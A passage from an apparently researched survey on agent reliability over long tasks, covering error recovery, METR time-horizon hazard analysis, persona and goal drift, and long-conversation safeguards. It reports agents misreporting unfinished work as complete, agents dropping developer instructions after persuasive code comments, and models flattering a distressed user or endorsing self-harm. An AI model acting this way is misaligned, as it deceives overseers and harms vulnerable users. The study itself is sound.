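Much of the pessimism about recovery comes from research on conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared giving a model complete instructions at once with revealing them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were revealed gradually. The researchers concluded that models that go wrong "get lost and do not recover". Typically, a model settles on a wrong interpretation while the request is still incomplete and doesn't correct it when later details arrive.

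Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a weakness in the models' abilities. They report that a method aimed at this gap considerably reduces the drop. Under either explanation, reasoning errors and false statements can spread from one of a model's replies to the next, as *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found. It also found that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers about the same.

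Agents can get feedback that a chat model lacks, because they see the results of their actions. If an agent types a city name into the wrong box, the next screenshot shows it there. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded agent runs on computer and web tasks, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them, or 52%, without help. The rate varied between models:

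| Model | Tasks | Errors the agent corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps in the computer tasks and three in the web tasks. *PruneTIR* (2026) similarly found that when models fix a failed tool call, they usually do so within a few turns. In its case studies, models that had made many failed calls stopped checking their work and jumped to a conclusion.

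Past mistakes may even help an agent recover from later ones. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. A record of a mistake and its correction could work as a useful example, just as a record of uncorrected mistakes works as a bad one. But Duan and colleagues observed the runs without changing the histories, so the errors agents repeat may just tend to be easier to fix.

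Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected only some, and 20.6% when they corrected none.

Recovery is much rarer when nothing signals that an action was wrong. For example, if a customer-service agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors like this from real agent runs and restored the exact situation just after each one, with the error still in place. Twelve models then continued from there, usually with a history that another model had written. To recover completely, a model had to fix the error and finish the task. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error.

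The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and in 27% when given a repair plan. Most of the other models almost never recovered without help. Telling them that there had been an error, or even where it was, made little difference.

These rates make agents look somewhat worse than they are, because some errors were impossible to fix and the researchers didn't know whether many others could be. But even when a fix was known to exist, GPT-6.1-sol recovered in only 54% of cases with a repair plan. Ordinary success rates can also include runs with unrepaired errors. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the usual test had left the original error in place, and some of these still had a duplicate payment.

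Low recovery rates are also why it isn't enough to delete mistakes from the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) restored 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over the work. When the history was left as it was, 50% of the next few entries ended up right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, only 44% did.

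Hiding the mistake by rewriting entries in the record made the models do worse, which suggests that the visible mistake was not the main problem. The false history probably led them to treat unfinished work as finished, although this doesn't explain why they also did worse on entries that the researchers had not rewritten. Leaving the mistake visible and adding a note with the correct value raised the result to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. However, a deployed system often won't know the correct value, and a note that pointed out the error without correcting it had no clear effect.

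## Does the risk of failure rise as a task goes on?

In the running-sum experiment, researchers could score every step because they knew each correct total. In a realistic job, such as repairing a program, they often know only whether the agent succeeded in the end. They can still look for something like fatigue in how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. To do this, they need to estimate the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. A tiring worker has a rising hazard rate. Such a worker is more likely to make a serious mistake during ten minutes of the tenth hour of a shift than during ten minutes of the second.

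As the calculation with a constant error rate showed, the success rate falls with task length even when an agent isn't getting worse. It would fall even if the agent became less likely to fail with each hour, because finishing a 20-hour task requires getting through the first ten hours and then ten more. The dispute is therefore about the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

### METR's time horizons

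Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, now six times each, and fits a curve:

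S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, S(t) is the predicted chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls around *h*.

Time in this formula is the time a person would need for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A two-hour task might therefore take an agent half an hour. Any fatigue in an agent would presumably depend on its own steps and the text in its context, which the curve leaves out.

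In early 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the model. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of them (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

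METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months.

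The trend is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of statistical method also affects horizons. In a METR note on modelling assumptions, Barry (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

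### From a constant hazard to a falling one

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for why an agent could do an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one that looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. It suggests that the agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of the task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. An agent with a 50% chance of completing the 8-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing the 16-hour one. Under this explanation, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

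If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

People didn't fit the pattern as well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. The graph also combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same result even if each person had a constant hazard.

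In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers often use to study failure and survival. It allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^*k*)

hazard at time *t* = (*k*/s) × (t/s)^(*k*−1)

The scale *s* sets how long the agent typically lasts. The shape *k* determines whether the hazard falls (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1), as it does for a machine part that wears out.

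Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power (t/10)^*k*. At 20 hours with *k* = 0.6, this is 0.5^1.52, or about 35%. Other values of *k* give quite different agents:

| Shape *k* | Hazard | Success at 20 hours | Chance of surviving the second 10 hours, after surviving the first | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
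| 0.6 | Falling | 35% | 70% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| 1 | Constant | 25% | 50% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1.5 | Rising | 14% | 28% | 4.7 hours | 36 minutes |

Only the agent with the rising hazard resembles a tired worker. It is the most reliable of the three on short tasks and the least reliable on long ones, because most of its failures come late in the work. The agent with the falling hazard fails mostly near the start, and its risk of failing next drops the longer it has run without failing.

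Hamilton's estimates of *k* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimate was below 1 for every model. If the curve describes what happens during a task, an agent's risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and a person's falls more steeply.

This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) wrote that a better fit from an extra parameter would have been weak evidence on its own, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. Ord was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord also noted that *k* had hardly changed as models improved, and that progress had come from the scale parameter instead. This means the hazard fell by about the same factor at every stage of the work. Ord points out in the web version of the 2025 essay that such a reduction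 lengthens the horizon at every level of reliability by that same factor.

The same fits leave the horizon at very high reliability uncertain. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull predicts a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable, which should have meant an unusually low *k*, yet its estimated *k* was similar to other models'.

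### How a mixture of tasks misleads

These curves show how often an agent succeeds on separate tasks of different lengths, not how its risk of failure changes during a single task. Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are hard and make the agent fail at a constant rate of 1 per hour. The other half are easy and have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour. The agent doesn't tire or improve during any task. Now suppose a researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart calculates a hazard from the average success rate:

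| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.11 |

The apparent hazard starts at 0.55, the average of the two rates. By two hours it has dropped to 0.23 and is moving towards 0.1, because most of the hard tasks have already failed and the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

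Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved which within-task hazards could produce the fitted curves. When β in METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. If each task follows a Weibull curve and tasks differ only in difficulty, any within-task *k* of at least β can produce the same METR curve. Hamilton's estimates likewise set only a lower limit on within-task *k*. For example, a fitted *k* of 0.6 rules out a within-task *k* of 0.5 but is compatible with 0.8, 1 or 2.

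In one of Zhao's simulations, each task had a constant hazard, but some tasks were harder than others. Fitting a single Weibull curve to the results gave a *k* of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models. An agent with a constant hazard on each task could therefore produce the finding that changed Ord's mind.

A METR curve has this problem if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, because β is then 1 or less. In Zhao's fit, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and an implied 80% horizon of about 68 minutes. Taken at face value, this is a steeply falling hazard, but the hazard within each task could be constant or rising.

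### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which reveals differences between tasks that the curve doesn't show. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the model, even though they take people similar amounts of time.

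Zhao uses the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Suppose a task has difficulty *Z*, which multiplies its hazard throughout. The chance of one success is then

p = exp(−*Z* × (t/s)^*k*)

and the chance of two successes is

p² = exp(−2*Z* × (t/s)^*k*) = exp(−*Z* × (2^(1/*k*) × t/s)^*k*)

Two successes at length *t* are therefore as likely as one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

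With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during a run, two fresh one-hour runs are safer than a single two-hour run, because neither includes the riskier second hour. If the hazard falls, the single long run is safer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding twice would be about 3.1 hours at *k* = 0.6, 5 hours at *k* = 1 and 6.3 hours at *k* = 1.5.

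Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases, with 170 and 228 tasks, and looked especially at models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Runs launched together could agree because of a shared server fault, for example, which would push the estimate towards a rising hazard. The safest estimates therefore use only pairs of runs from different batches. Zhao reports 1/*k*, and converting the results to *k* gives:

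| Model | *k* in the older release (95% interval) | *k* in the newer release (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.31 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.31 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.14 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.87 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.22 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.27 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.64 to 33.3) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.5 (0.84 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.7) |
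| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

All the estimates are above 1. The whole interval is also above 1 for all five models in the older release and three of the five in the newer one. Claude Opus 4.6, whose METR curve looked like a steeply falling hazard, has an estimate of 1.8, although its interval just includes 1, which would mean a constant hazard. Across both releases, no model of any size had an interval entirely below 1. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than showing that the hazard doesn't fall.

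The result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times. With all pairs of runs, nine of ten leading models had intervals entirely above 1. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten did. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the median estimate also fell. Across all 20 models in the newer release, it corresponds to a *k* of about 1.5 with every task and 1.3 with only the timed tasks. Zhao could not identify the reason. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments.

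### Is a long task a short one continued?

The method requires several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs must be independent once task difficulty is fixed. Zhao checked whether runs from the same batch agreed more than others and found no clear sign that they did, but the test would usually miss a modest correlation. The mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with length, and METR must not have rerun, say, the hardest long tasks more often than others. The estimates also assume that METR's formula correctly describes the overall curve.

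Random errors in measuring human times tend to make *k* look smaller than it is, so they could hide a rising hazard. Errors that arise when METR assigns the same estimated time to tasks whose true times differ don't necessarily have this effect. The data don't show which kind of error is more common.

The most important assumption for fatigue is that the first hour of a ten-hour task carries the same risk of failure as a one-hour task of the same difficulty. Without it, *k* can't be read as a change in risk during the work. METR can't test this assumption with its data because it never observes the same task at two lengths.

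Zhao's method gives a *k* above 1 if difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need, even when nothing about the agent gets worse during a run. METR chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts, and says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A ten-hour task may require an idea that no one-hour task does, and an agent that can't find that idea will fail even if its performance never declines.

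The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard per human minute can appear to rise or fall just because some minutes add more difficulty for the agent than others.

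METR's November update could make this problem larger, because if longer tasks are also more open-ended, they differ from short ones in kind as well as length. On one judgement-heavy task in the update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Failures like that could lower success on long tasks even if models don't get worse as they work.

METR's data therefore provide no good evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. They provide limited evidence that the risk of failure rises in models released up to early 2026, but Zhao regards another explanation as equally consistent with the data. The step-by-step experiments on simple tasks are better evidence of decline within a run because they hold the task fixed.

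Zhao proposes applying the same control to longer work by testing nested versions of one task, with several runs at each length. For example, an agent might convert 5, 10, 20 or 40 files of a program to a new format. The researchers would put the files in random order so that later ones were no harder on average, and score each file separately. They could also insert an error partway through some runs to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from differences in difficulty and from the agent's ability to recover. The hazard would be rising within the task if agents that had converted the first 35 files correctly were more likely to fail on the next five than they had been on the first five.

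## Do character and goals drift during a long session?

The experiments so far mostly measured whether a model gets the right answer, but an agent can also work skillfully toward the wrong goal. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a website load faster while keeping it usable for blind visitors. In the first hour, the agent compresses the images and keeps their written descriptions, but in the fifth hour it deletes the descriptions to save a few more kilobytes. The site still works and loads faster than before, so a test of programming skill would show no decline.

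Goal drift is movement away from the objective an agent received, and persona drift is movement away from the character that developers trained or told a model to keep. For example, a model that starts as a careful assistant may end up flattering the user or describing a childhood it never had. Both kinds of drift can happen without any loss of skill, so researchers have to measure them separately from skill.

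### The Assistant Axis

Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, so they can write in many voices. Later training makes them answer as a helpful AI assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from that default. Their method needs access to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes each token, so they used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

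The researchers drew up a list of 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model filtered out the answers that didn't really play the part. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, and did the same for answers in which the model played no character. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

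Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the characters

A response's position on the axis depends on how far its activations point in this direction. Reviewers and consultants fall near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards near the other. A separate analysis found that, in all three models, the characters differed most from each other along a direction similar to the Assistant Axis.

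Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A harder push often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The axis is probably not the only useful measure of persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction and used it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as unique.

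### Topic matters as well as length

Lu and colleagues tested how models move along the axis by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Where each response fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while messages that disclosed emotional distress or demanded to know what the model experiences moved it away.

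A model can also return to its assistant persona during a conversation. In one case, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information, and it readily gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

Like self-conditioning and unlike fatigue, the effect depends on what the turns contain. Length still matters indirectly, because each message responds to the last, and a long conversation lets the user and the model lead each other further from where they began.

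The case studies show how this can happen. In one, a user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen, which hedged at first. The user kept pushing, and later mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and went on to call the user a pioneer. In another, Llama first described itself as a source of help and information. It later claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. People or other models played the users in these conversations, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

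Across many role-play prompts, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), but distance alone doesn't make a response harmful. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop a model from moving too far, which they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

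new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, *h*·*v* is the current position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of *v* and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

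Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit them by assigning the model a persona. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings were chosen using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

The 60% figure also comes from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, not from gradual drift. The evidence that capping reduces drift comes from a few replayed conversations. With capping, Qwen hedged its claims about AI consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. None of the three models was among the most capable even at the time, and none used reasoning in the tests. Capping also requires control over the model's internal calculations, which developers who rent a model through a company's servers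 usually don't have.

### Persona drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stay in character, using 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, the longest of which had 2,484 user turns. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy after the model answered so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

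Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. In one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real history than after filler. After filler, for example, one model said it had no preferences, but after the real history it chose Python.

This drift was often present at the earliest point measured and then persisted, so it didn't build up like tiredness. Compaction did not reliably remove it. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, as did the same session in shuffled order. The models seem to have responded to the general style of a working session rather than to how much work they had done. A single short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all cases, although placebo exchanges suggest that this was a general reset of style, not specific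 to the reminder.

A change in favourite programming language is harmless in itself, but the same histories also affected how models did their work. When the researchers asked for a single command and nothing else, some models added unwanted text. But when the models continued the original task, they made more accurate tool calls with the real history than without it, probably because it contained useful information about the task. The same context can therefore shift a model's persona and improve its work. The comparison used contexts of only about 30,000 characters, so it is weak evidence about sessions with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

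### Goal drift under pressure

Goals are easier to score than character if the agent has to choose between two of them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to change. The main drift score was

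drift = share of budget put into goal-aligned stocks without pressure − the same share with pressure

so an agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

The wording of the goal strongly affected drift. When agents were simply told to maximise profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted most. When they were told that profit was their only goal and to ignore emissions completely, drift nearly disappeared.

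In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but it occasionally failed to sell the high-emission stocks it already held. The other agents also drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

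Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and nearly all drift scores fell sharply. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose as they added more of these replies. They concluded that agents drift mostly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as self-conditioning leads models to repeat errors. The second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal.

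### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then had each newer model spend ten steps continuing a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally drifted further. With thinking turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the right goal. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero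 drift within ten steps.

These models also inherited the portfolio. In the hardest version, most of them invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought for the temporary goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told agents to use the whole budget. But GPT-5 mini also did worse after a takeover when a less explicit prompt left out that requirement, so some apparent drift may come from uncertainty about what the instruction covers.

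A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the original instruction to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently failed to switch. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Many people would consider drift an improvement here, but a drift score measures disobedience to an instruction regardless of whether the instruction was good.

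Models also drift more easily toward some goals than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average. In one experiment, the instructions told the agent to save time by not rechecking users' login tokens, while comments in the code argued for better security. GPT-5 mini broke this instruction in none of its runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth task. It drifted little when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

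Each task also exposed the agent to more comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more persuasion. But the runs without comments suggest that persuasion mattered more. When GPT-5 mini was told to keep personal data in full to make it more useful, it almost never broke this rule in runs without comments but almost always did in runs with them. A worker who changes course after repeated warnings from colleagues isn't necessarily tired, and may be right. The risk is that anyone who can add comments to the code could use false warnings to override the developer's instructions.

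### Does drift keep growing?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for staying on goal. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less alike.

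If *D* is the divergence at one turn, their fitted model predicts the next as

next *D* = *D* + *a* + *b* × *D* + random noise

When *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The expected change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*, the level at which the model should settle. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432, which gives a level of about 20.4. Suppose the divergence starts at 10. Without noise, the next values are

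10 → 24.9 → 18.5 → 21.2 → 20.0

Each turn multiplies the remaining gap by 1 + *b*, or −0.432, so the divergence overshoots by less each time and soon settles.

These figures come from a task in which the model had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6 lowered the fitted level from 20.4 to 17.6. But with reminders *b* was −2.444, so each turn would multiply the gap by −1.444, and the equation predicts growing swings, not a stable level. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the fitted level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

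A negative *b* is also weak evidence that something pulls the model back. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, *b* would be about −1, close to the −1.049 for Llama 3.1 70B without reminders. The fit also uses only seven changes, because there were only eight turns. The results suggest that drift doesn't always accumulate, but they can't show what happens over hundreds of steps.

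A second experiment gives better evidence for reminders. Three small or older models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The best argument that drift has a limit may be that it depends on the pressure in the context, which doesn't have to keep increasing. But drift can level off at a bad point, as it did when GPT-5 mini broke the security experiment's rule in every run and couldn't drift any further.

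Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between two models on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. The regions were distinct, but this doesn't prove that the conversations had stopped changing by turn 20.

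When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Fatigue doesn't usually make one person resemble another in this way. The models often influenced each other unequally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way toward the region where its partner usually ended up, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. In a team of agents, the direction of drift may therefore depend on which models work together as well as on how long they work.

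### Safeguards in long conversations

Drift is most serious when it weakens a model's safety behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intentions, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The weights don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" here must mean that the training has less influence on the model's answers as the context grows.

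Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The October version of GPT-5 also stayed safe for longer than the August version. It isn't clear whether the 95% figure is for individual replies or whole conversations. If the figure is for replies, and each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 risky requests would have only a 36% chance of staying safe throughout.

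In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so if these are relative gains, the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measured more than the effect of length, because the model had to recognise when something the user said earlier made a later request dangerous.

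In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar weakness in agents. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training one of them to remember better kept it aligned for longer, though OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement. All of these results come from the company's own tests and predate GPT-6 Astra, so they show that training can reduce the problem but not how much of it remains in current models.

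## What degrades over weeks, when each session starts fresh?

A personal assistant might open a new session every morning with an empty context, so nothing that builds up in the context can make it worse on day 60 than on day 1. But its saved notes and the files it has edited carry over, so damage to them can build up over weeks.

The damage can be in the work itself. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for coding agents, contains 198 cases in which an agent reported its work as complete although it still failed hidden tests. A new agent then receives the original request and the faulty work, but no record of how the first agent produced it.

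Damage to stored memory is harder to see. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use "aging" for the loss of reliability over many sessions as an agent's memory changes, and they describe four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
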